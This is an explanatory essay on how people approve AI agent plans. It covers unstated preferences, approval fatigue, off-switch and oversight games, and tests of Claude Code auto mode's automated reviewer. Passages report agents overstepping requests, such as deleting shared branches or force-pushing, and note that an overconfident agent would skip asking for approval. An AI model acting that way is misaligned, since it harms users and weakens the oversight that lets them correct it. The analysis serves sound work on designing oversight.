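# Approving agent plans when only the requester holds the context to judge them

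## What an approver is asked to judge

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person and chooses most of the steps itself. Agents search the web, write and run code, send messages and spend money. Because some of these steps are expensive or hard to undo, many products pause the agent at certain points, show the person what comes next, and continue only if the person approves. Plan approval is the form of this in which the person sees several proposed steps before any are taken and answers yes, no, or yes with changes. It resembles a manager signing off a proposal, except that the approver is usually the person who wanted the work done, and may be the only one who knows what would make the result right.

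The approver is the requester, whom the literature also calls the principal or the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes requesters as pursuing their own goal with the agent while also overseeing it, which means granting permissions, checking its choices and foreseeing what might follow. These two jobs conflict because people delegate a task to stop thinking about it, and approval requires them to do some of that thinking.

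### From request to ticket

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) counts software as an agent if it plans and acts on its own towards a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes programs that only complete lines of code. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model receives the request and proposes an action, such as a search. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. This repeats until the task is complete.

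Suppose Ruth, who lives in Edinburgh, types, "Book me a flight to London for Thursday's meeting, back the same day." Her agent can read her calendar, which shows the meeting running from 11:00 to 14:00, and can use airline websites and a stored card. After searching, it presents a plan to book a 07:10 flight out and a 19:10 flight home, charge £148 to the stored card, and send the ticket to her inbox. The record is everything that someone other than Ruth could consult to judge the plan. Here it consists of the request, the calendar, the web pages and the agent's own notes.

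Ruth can have a say at several points, and she sees something different at each. Before there is a plan, the agent can ask her questions, such as whether she needs to be home by a certain time. She can also leave standing instructions that apply to every trip. Dhanorkar and colleagues call such advance limits a priori control, and they call the back-and-forth over goals and drafts co-planning. Getting a requester to state preferences in any of these ways is called elicitation. Each question interrupts the requester, and some products discourage asking them. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" for long stretches of uninterrupted work. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this mode nudges the model to keep going without clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a stored set of instructions explicitly relies on them.

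In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions the software blocks changes to the user's source files until the user approves. The user can send the plan back with comments or rewrite parts of it in a text editor. The user can also approve the plan and still review each later edit, or approve it and switch the session to auto mode, in which most actions go ahead without asking the user. Choosing auto mode matters more than it seems to, because it may be the requester's last decision before the work is finished.

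A permission prompt covers one action, such as running a command or sending a message. Booking agents tend to show one just before payment. In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, a reporter had the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser book a Southwest flight. The agent picked the fare class, filled in the reporter's details and then paused for confirmation, as the reporter had told it to. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT also asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email.

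A permission prompt shows little of what an approver needs to consider. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. For Ruth, a prompt to pay £148 to the airline has a similar defect. The amount is fair and the payee is genuine, but neither fact helps determine whether she should be on that plane. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information someone needs to judge an action may not be in the action.

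Better safeguards around the approval prompt can stop an agent from buying something that wasn't approved, but they don't help the approver judge the plan. On 12 November 2026 four companies, Mastercard among them, announced a live demonstration in which an agent found, booked and paid for an airline ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the traveller approved the specific booking and price, and Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction, so that a purchase that differed from it would not go through. This protects Ruth against an agent that buys something else, but if she has approved the 19:10, the payment goes through even if that is the wrong flight.

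She can also watch the agent at work, or check the result afterwards. Checking afterwards is often good enough for code, which a developer can restore to an earlier version, but it helps less with a non-refundable ticket. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends fitting human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, with a mix of approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review.

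A third-party reviewer, such as a colleague, a company travel desk or a second AI model, may do the checking instead of Ruth at any of these points, judging from the record. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model examines actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several paid plans would start with this reviewer in place of routine permission prompts. How much the requester loses when a third party reviews the plan depends on what is wrong with it.

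### Three ways for the plan to be wrong

Suppose the plan has Ruth flying on Friday, contrary to the request, or landing at 11:40, after the meeting has begun. Anyone with the request can catch either error by comparing the plan with it, and so can a program.

Or suppose the cheapest fare comes from an unknown website that requires a bank transfer and a scan of Ruth's passport. Nothing in her request rules this out. A reviewer who has never met her can still object to the plan as harmful, because general knowledge of what people want is enough to tell that hardly any traveller would agree to it.

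Even with the right date and a reputable seller, the plan can be bad. On Thursday Ruth has to collect her son from his after-school club by six, because her husband, who normally does it, is away this week. They agreed this over breakfast and neither of them wrote it down. The 19:10 flight lands at half past eight, too late for her to collect him. The plan still satisfies every word of the request, and a sensible stranger would see no reason to object to it.

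The six o'clock pick-up is an unstated preference, something the requester wants or would object to that appears in neither the request nor the record. A plan that goes wrong on such a point is a preference-dependent failure, meaning that it is wrong for this requester but right for another who made the same request. Some of these failures are minor, such as not booking an aisle seat, but others are more serious than the word "preference" suggests, such as leaving a child waiting outside a locked building.

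Ruth's colleague Owen could type the same sentence. He also lives in Edinburgh and has the same meeting in his calendar, but he is free that evening and hopes to have a drink with the client afterwards. The 19:10 suits him, and the 15:30 return that Ruth needed would spoil his trip. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that some ambiguities depend on facts about the user that are missing from the prompt and that no model, however capable, can supply. A third-party reviewer lacks those facts too, and so cannot tell Ruth's case from Owen's.

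Suppose six morning flights reach London in time for the meeting and seven return flights leave after it. Then 6 × 7 = 42 itineraries fit what Ruth typed. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several different results and she wants only some of them. Two of the seven return flights land early enough for the pick-up, so only 6 × 2 = 12 itineraries will do. Any competent reviewer can confirm that a plan is one of the 42, but only Ruth can confirm that it is one of the 12.

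In real plans, however, what looks like a universal harm can depend on the user's preferences. If the unknown seller is a tiny agency with an ugly website, but Ruth's employer books all travel through it, the payment that would alarm a stranger is exactly what she wants. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives a similar example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is wrong for a user who wants a specialist booking service to have them, and also for a user who never wants them shared.

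Overreach, an action that goes beyond what the stated task calls for, mixes the kinds in another way. Suppose the agent emails the client to move the meeting to noon because a later flight is cheaper. A reviewer can see from the record that nobody asked for this, but can't tell from it whether Ruth would be grateful or mortified.

People also leave many requirements unsaid because everybody knows them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests AI agents on such cases. In one, a user asks an agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor and obviously does not want internal remarks about pricing to be included. The test keeps only requirements that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings and that people broadly share, and experts screened out the quirks of individual authors. That is a sensible rule for a fair test, but it excludes the problem discussed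 here, because Ruth's Thursday evening is neither discoverable nor broadly shared.

When the requester writes down the relevant context, other people can check a plan against it. Had Ruth put "collect Sam, 18:00" in her calendar, anyone could have caught the 19:10 as easily as a wrong date. A standing instruction such as "home by six on school days unless I say otherwise" would do the same for every later trip. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that what is "obvious" to humans is often invisible to agents, and written instructions are the simplest remedy. But Wang and colleagues point out that users cannot settle every permission in advance, because new sub-goals come up while the agent works, and much the same seems true of preferences. Ruth would have had to foresee that her flight request affected child care, and she may well not think of the pick-up until she sees a return time.

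### When the yes is worth little

Ruth's advantage over other reviewers therefore depends on what she remembers. Nothing on the screen is false, but she has to look at "19:10", think about Thursday evening and recall the conversation at breakfast. Four terms describe how this can go wrong. They refer to different things, but writers often use them interchangeably.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, takes its definition from Mosier and colleagues, for whom automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two sorts of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when Ruth assumes the return flight is fine because the agent gave no warning about it.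 In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as Ruth would if she noticed the late hour but deferred to the agent's label of "best option". The European Union's AI Act also uses the term. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable human overseers to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Medical writers distinguish a related problem, automation complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it as people being least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks on hand and their shift is nearly over.

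Habituation is the loss of attention that comes from seeing a prompt many times. It doesn't require trust in the agent. Ruth might think poorly of her agent's judgment and still click "Confirm" before reading the line above it, because she has clicked the same box so often. Familiarity can also carry over from elsewhere. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites earlier work on consent dialogs, which people accept by rule of thumb when they resemble boilerplate they already know. An approver may therefore pay little attention even to a new product's first prompt.

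Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people ceasing, over time, to pay close attention to what they approve, and *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) calls much the same thing consent fatigue. Wang and colleagues give the example of a single programming task that can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file written, command run or outside service called. Even if every prompt looked different and none became familiar, the fortieth would probably get less thought than the second. Changing how prompts look is therefore meant to counter habituation, while fatigue calls for fewer prompts. Neither does much about an approver who reads everything carefully and believes the agent knows best.

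Rubber-stamp approval means approving a plan without making a judgment that could have led to a no. Ruth may glance at a travel plan for only two seconds, but she has judged it if she would have rejected a bad return time. If she studies the fare rules for ten minutes but would have approved any itinerary with a decent price, she hasn't judged the point that matters. A deadline or a prompt that leaves out the deciding fact can also lead to rubber-stamping. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

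Rubber-stamp approvals are also hard to spot from the outside. If Ruth and Owen both approve the 19:10 without thinking about it, Owen still has a pleasant evening, and the product's log contains two identical entries.

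## Why an outside reviewer cannot see an unstated preference

Ruth and Owen left identical log entries, so a reviewer who had studied their trips beforehand could not have used those records to tell their unstated preferences apart. This keeps the reviewer's error rate above a certain minimum, however good the reviewer is.

### Same record, same verdict

Suppose a third-party reviewer reads Ruth's record and approves or rejects the 19:10 flight. Owen's record is the same, so he gets the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

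The argument extends to any number of people. Let p be the share of people leaving this record for whom the plan is right. A reviewer who always approves is wrong for a share 1 − p of them, and one who always rejects is wrong for a share p. A reviewer who approves at random with probability q errs at the rate q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a weighted average of those two rates and so can't be lower than min(p, 1 − p). If the 19:10 suits 80% of the people who leave Ruth's record, even a reviewer who reads records perfectly errs on at least one plan in five.

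This limit does not depend on how the reviewer reasons, so it applies equally to a colleague, a company travel desk and an AI model far more capable than today's. It also applies to a committee. If ten models read the same record and vote, the result still depends on that record alone. The vote may correct a member who overlooked the date, which lowers the error rate towards the floor but never below it. Going below the floor requires a fact from outside the record, which Ruth's husband could supply.

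The bound covers only reviewers who must answer yes or no. A reviewer who can't tell Ruth from Owen may still know that travellers differ about when they need to be home, and can pass the question on. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, for example, returns "unknown" when its evidence is incomplete. That verdict refers to gaps in a file's history, but a reviewer could also use it for gaps in what the requester has said.

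### What a veto and a question are worth

Some errors do more harm than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, only the requester knows which value is correct, and doing nothing is worth 0. The comparisons between these numbers carry over to other cases.

| Who decides | Working | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
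| The agent acts, or an outside reviewer approves | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| An attentive requester with a veto | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| A requester who reads with probability a and otherwise approves | 8a + 2(1 − a) | 2 + 6a |
| An outside reviewer with a 90% accurate clue | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 | 6.6 |
| A requester whose answer leads to a plan worth 9 in the bad case | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 | 9.8 |

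The outside reviewer is right to approve, since an average of 2 is better than 0. If the bad case were worth −50 instead of −30, the average would be −2, and the reviewer should reject the plan for everyone, including the four people in five who wanted it. Each policy is the best anyone can do with the record.

When the requester reads a prompt, she prevents an expected loss of 6 (0.2 × 30). If each prompt's interruption subtracts 1, whether or not she reads it, prompting her is worthwhile only if she reads more than one prompt in six (6a > 1, where a is the share she reads).

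Even when only the requester knows what she wants, she isn't necessarily the one who should approve the plan, because a reviewer may have a clue to her preference. Suppose Ruth's calendar indicates her preference correctly nine times in ten. A reviewer who follows it gets 6.6, and Ruth does better only if she reads more than about 77% of her prompts (4.6 ÷ 6).

Ruth and the reviewer can also share the work. If the reviewer approves the plans that the calendar supports and sends Ruth the rest, she sees only 26 plans in 100. The average is 7.4 if she reads each one, but it falls back to 2 if she approves them unread, and the reviewer would have done better to block them.

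A question can achieve more than a perfect veto, which only stops the plan. If Ruth rejects the 19:10, she still has no ticket. Asking her "Do you need to be home by a certain time?" lets the agent find the 15:30, which is worth 9 after accounting for its slightly higher price. An approver who can edit the plan may reach the same result, but she has to notice the problem without a question to prompt her.

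Asking can also fail. An answer helps only if it could change the plan, and an answer about window seats wouldn't. The right question is worth 7.8 more than acting at once. If only one question in four addresses what matters, the average gain falls to 1.95, before subtracting the nuisance of the other three.

### Why an agent would wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have reason to let a person stop it. The paper is about switching a robot off, but its game has the same moves as plan approval. The robot can act at once, announce an action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or stops it. Both receive a payoff of U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

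A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0), while the best the robot can do alone is max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the average it expects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference Δ. They prove that with a rational human, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. For Ruth's trip, waiting is worth 8 and the best the robot can do alone is 2, so Δ is 6. They compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

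Δ shrinks as the robot grows more certain. If Ruth's agent put the chance of the bad case at 1% instead of 20%, it would calculate a gain of only 0.3 from waiting, less than the loss of 1 from an interruption. It would therefore skip the approval, without any hostile motive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers can't make an agent safe simply by making it as unsure as possible.

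They also consider humans who choose badly. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's answers track what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the overrides were random.

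If a requester approves everything, π = 1 whatever the plan is worth. Then π′ and the chance that she overrides a plan the agent expects to be good are both zero, so Δ is zero. Waiting for her gains nothing, and it is a net loss if interrupting her does any harm. A requester who approves half of all plans at random is worse, because in the worked example she lowers the average from 2 to 1.

In their detailed analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a "noisily rational" human, who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That assumption seems wrong for plan approval. Ruth would take great care over a decision she knew could leave her son outside a locked building, but the screen shows a return time, and she has to think about it to realize what is at stake.

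Later work has changed other parts of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated it as a game of incomplete information, in which the action's value is random and only the human learns it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier version that modelled an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. The objection is fair, at least for approvals, because a person clicking through prompts isn't trying to get the worst result.

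*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists conditions that weaken the case for deferring, including an irrational human, an overconfident agent and a wrong starting belief about the human's values. It also discusses a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had admitted. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. An agent with another source may prefer to bypass her, learn what it needs and then decide. A booking agent, for example, might read Ruth's messages instead of asking her.

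### When the agent knows something too

Ruth knows about the pick-up, but the agent may know that the 15:30 fare is non-refundable or that the airline often cancels that flight. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks. In its main example, a human wants some files deleted. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

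| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. The best policy is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. This raises the average to 7/4, although it bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

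The gain comes partly from what the human learns when the agent asks for approval. If she knows the agent's policy, the request is evidence that the code is modern. In a variant of the example, Garber and colleagues give the human more detailed knowledge of her own system. Under the best policy, the agent then asks less often, even though the average payoff rises. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the person.

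They also prove that one side can decide alone without loss if it knows everything the other knows, or if either side can tell the other everything it has observed. This applies to both remedies for Ruth's problem, since questions give the agent her information and a good display of the plan gives her the agent's. But their proofs assume that giving feedback takes no effort, an assumption that fails under approval fatigue.

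Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, restore the cost and extend the game to many steps. At each step, the agent either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either lets things run ("trust") or steps in ("oversee"). Both choose simultaneously, because a person can't be available for every decision, and overseeing has an effect only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting more independently, the human's payoff does not fall. One condition is that deferring reduces the agent's payoff. Another is that a single shared function captures how each side's choices change its own payoff. They treat these conditions as a specification for designers to meet, since the conditions are not guaranteed to hold on their own.

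Both sides have private knowledge in the game in Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, whereas neither does in Overman and Bayati's. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. She therefore expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and lets the robot go ahead. She would intervene only if she put the risk above about 34%.

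If the robot asks and the operator thinks the request is routine, she still relies on her own figure of +49 and approves. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that expects this doesn't ask, and the stack comes down. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is bad, she knows to stop it when it asks. Before anyone knows the shelf's state, that understanding yields 96 more on average than always letting the robot proceed, even allowing for the robot's doubt about whether this operator would mind.

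Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, or scarce enough to be informative. A product that asks before every action does neither, because each prompt looks the same whether or not the agent has found a reason to worry. But even scarce requests can convey only what the agent knows. Ruth's agent has no reason to single out the 19:10, so if it asked only when it saw danger, it would not ask about that flight.

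### The right to decide and the power to decide

Long before software agents existed, economists asked why people with the right to reject a proposal so often approve it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's board may have formal authority while its managers have real authority.

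In their model, a principal and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with her effort, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how closely their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

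EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Setting B = 8, e = 1, α = 1/4 and E = a gives 8a + 2(1 − a), or 2 + 6a, minus the cost of her effort. This is the same formula as for a requester who reads only some of her prompts.

The uninformed principal approves because the proposal is good for her on average, while a project she picked blindly might be terrible. She "optimally rubber-stamps", in Aghion and Tirole's words, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority. So a person who is neither biased nor lazy can weigh the odds correctly, decide that reading isn't worth the effort, and approve.

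How hard an approver checks proposals depends on how good they usually are. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she investigates until the expected gain from a little more effort, (1 − αe)B, no longer exceeds the burden of making it. That gain falls as the subordinate becomes more diligent or more closely aligned with her. In the worked example, if only 2% of plans are bad instead of 20%, approving unread yields 9.2 and reading adds just 0.6, a tenth of what it added before. Each bad plan that gets approved still loses 30. As agents improve, sensible people will read less, so a growing share of the bad plans will be approved unread.

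Two extensions of the model fit agents well. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and so does someone running several agents at once. When delay reduces a project's value, the superior investigates briefly or not at all. Ruth is in roughly this position when a fare expires in ten minutes.

Aghion and Tirole also see a use for authority held by an uninformed person. If some projects would do real harm, she can withhold approval until the subordinate provides evidence that his isn't one of them. A requester could likewise refuse any booking that doesn't list the return time and refund terms. This works for facts the agent has and can prove, so it may help Ruth notice the 19:10 return, but she still has to connect it with Thursday evening.

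The analogy has limits. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate wants different things from the principal, and she may benefit from checking his work less because overruling him too often reduces his initiative. A booking agent that chooses the wrong flight may not know what Ruth wants, and she has no obvious reason to check less to protect its initiative.

### When to interrupt

The models above mostly consider one decision at a time, but a long task offers many points to stop and check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat choosing among these points as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including travel planning and document processing. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, people usually confirmed that the result was off, went back through the steps to diagnose the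 first error, corrected it, and then waited while the agent redid the rest.

The model gives each step a probability of going right and assumes that once one step fails, everything after it is wrong too. Small errors compound quickly. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed in only about 35% of runs. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task has three parts:

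- the time to confirm the state at step j
- the probability that all is well, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each place the first error might be, its probability multiplied by the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work and then finish the task from there

An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the total time. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a five-step task in which the steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every confirmation, diagnosis and redo takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule checks after the second, third and fifth, so the two least reliable steps are checked separately and the last two share a check.

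In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents at shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

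These results support checking early, but they provide little evidence about unstated preferences. Participants compared the agent's work with a goal they were given, such as a list of office supplies to put in a shopping cart. Anyone with the list could have done the same. The model assumes that users recognise a wrong result on inspection and that right and wrong are clearly distinct. Zhou and colleagues found a case that did not fit these assumptions in their first study, when an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links and two participants failed to identify an error. Whether the choice was wrong depended on the traveller, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as arguably suboptimal but not objectively wrong.

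Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the success probabilities from benchmark runs and usage data, which show how often an agent clicks the wrong button or skips a step. The probabilities would have to measure something else to cover Ruth's case, because her agent can execute every step correctly and still buy the wrong ticket. A schedule meant to catch such failures would place its checks where requesters' preferences differ, such as the choice of return flight, even if agents execute that step correctly every time.

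The schedule also relies on the user checking carefully. Once she has verified a state, the model treats every earlier step as correct and starts any later diagnosis from there. If she approved that state without looking, the search starts after any earlier error, and the extra check may leave her worse off than having none.

### What requesters know and what records reveal

So far Ruth has known what she wants, even if she needed reminding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't write down her utility function, but that her actions at least roughly follow one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard model in this field, the assistance game, in which human and robot share a utility function that only the human knows. One way to relax this model, named in the paper's title, is to allow incomplete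 preferences, where a person may compare two outcomes and neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Ruth might have no settled ranking between paying £90 more for the early flight and asking a neighbour to collect Sam.

If the requester hasn't ranked two outcomes, neither answer from an outside reviewer is a mistake, and the error bound doesn't apply to that pair. Her own approval doesn't show a preference either, because the prompt required an answer. Some people decide what they want only once the task is under way, so their answer may depend on when the agent asks.

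Perhaps more often, a requester knows roughly what she wants but misjudges some plans. If Ruth reads every plan but judges only 90% of them correctly, her average is 6.6, the same as the reviewer with the calendar. If she reads only a fraction a of the plans, still judging 90% of those correctly, her average is 2 + 4.6a. Her advantage over other reviewers therefore shrinks as her self-knowledge gets worse and as the record gets better.

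Two travellers seldom have identical records once an agent can search their email and past bookings, and each extra fact divides the people who looked alike into smaller groups. The lowest possible error rate is then an average of min(p, 1 − p) over those groups. In the worked example, following a clue that is right with probability s yields 14s − 6, which is better than approving everything if the clue is more than about 57% accurate. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* detected 89.2% of 120 violations where the user's restrictions were already in writing, such as "summary totals only".

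Past approvals are a much poorer source. Suppose Ruth reads one prompt in ten, approves the rest unread, and gets a bad plan 20% of the time. Of every 100 plans, she approves about 98, of which about 18 are bad. Learning that she approved a plan therefore raises the probability that it suited her from 80% to less than 82%. A refusal is much stronger evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't show what was wrong. Ruth might refuse the 19:10 flight because of the hour, the airline or the price. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach, and what an agent may do from what the user intended.

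Even an honest and detailed history can mislead. Ruth's husband normally collects their son, so her past bookings may well show many late returns that caused no trouble. An agent or reviewer that learned from those bookings would be right in most weeks, but this Thursday it would wrongly approve the 19:10, and with more confidence than a reviewer who had never seen them.

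## Tests of automated reviewers that stand in for the requester

Three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, can send approval requests to a model instead of the user. Like any third-party reviewer, that model judges from the record. The best-documented of these reviewers is the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach this reviewer. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. The user can inspect and undo the edits later with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. The reviewer handles the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and calls to outside services. Because edits to the project skip review, the reviewer doesn't check whether the agent is building the program the user had in mind. If she wanted a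 plain list of products and the agent wrote a rotating carousel, she has to notice that herself.

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own remarks, which could sway the reviewer, and the results of its commands, which could contain hostile text. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never used that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But when Anthropic restored the removed text, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions, Anthropic's term for overreach by an agent that is trying to help. Without the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

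The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons through the decision in a second pass. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about harm, such as irreversible deletions, weakened security and changes to shared systems. After checking these rules, the reviewer looks for an exception, such as installing software that the project already lists, and then considers whether the user authorised this particular action. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as authorisation.

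This approach has the reviewer check a plan against what the user said, which a third party can do without knowing what she wants. To judge a mass deletion, for example, the reviewer only needs to know whether she asked for one. But the approach is little help to Ruth, because the 19:10 fits her request and breaks no rule about harm.

### Anthropic's own test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported how the reviewer had handled real actions from its employees' sessions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions (about 40) and let through 17% of 52 overeager ones (about nine). The first pass alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate because that pass would also have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

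The reviewer missed nine of only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first pass and to choose what the reviewer receives, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The sample therefore excludes unwanted actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed, some of which may be among the 10,000 ordinary actions.

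Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its staff designed both the reviewer and the test. But it published the unflattering 17% figure, which it calls "the honest number", and it writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (an upload that overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly took something the user had said or done as permission. For example, when one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for others to review), the reviewer took this to cover a force-push. It also gave too much weight to a single earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that helped more than it hurt.

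A reviewer that interpreted requests more carefully would avoid some of these errors, since "Clean up the PR" doesn't mention overwriting history. But some developers who type those words do want a force-push, a common way to tidy a messy series of changes. A stricter reviewer would block their force-pushes too, which may be why the fixes failed.

### Two requests that only the user can settle

Anthropic gives two examples, adapted from its incident log, of actions that auto mode should block. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and copies may exist on the user's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant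 only the branches on her own computer.

Two developers with identical projects could type this request, one wanting the server tidied and the other horrified at the idea. Blocking is the better policy if a needless block wastes a few minutes and a wrong deletion destroys a week's work, but the reviewer would still be guessing which developer is asking.

In the other example, the user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anyone with access to the computers can look up who owns the job, which resolves part of the uncertainty. But if the user owns two jobs with similar names, she may have to say which one she meant.

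Blocking an action leaves both questions unanswered. The agent must then find another route, and the software brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds a safer way on its own or asks the user directly. A safer way may not solve the problem as asking does. For example, deleting only the local branches harms nobody but leaves the first developer with a cluttered server that she may now believe is clean.

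### Putting context into the record

Users can give the reviewer some of the context it lacks. Auto mode's settings include a description of the user's "environment", which lists the websites, storage and internal services that the user trusts. By default the reviewer treats only the code repository in use as trusted, so it can mistake an upload to a company's own storage for a leak. Listing that storage lets the reviewer distinguish those uploads from leaks. A similar entry would clear the travel agency that Ruth's employer always uses, despite its ugly website.

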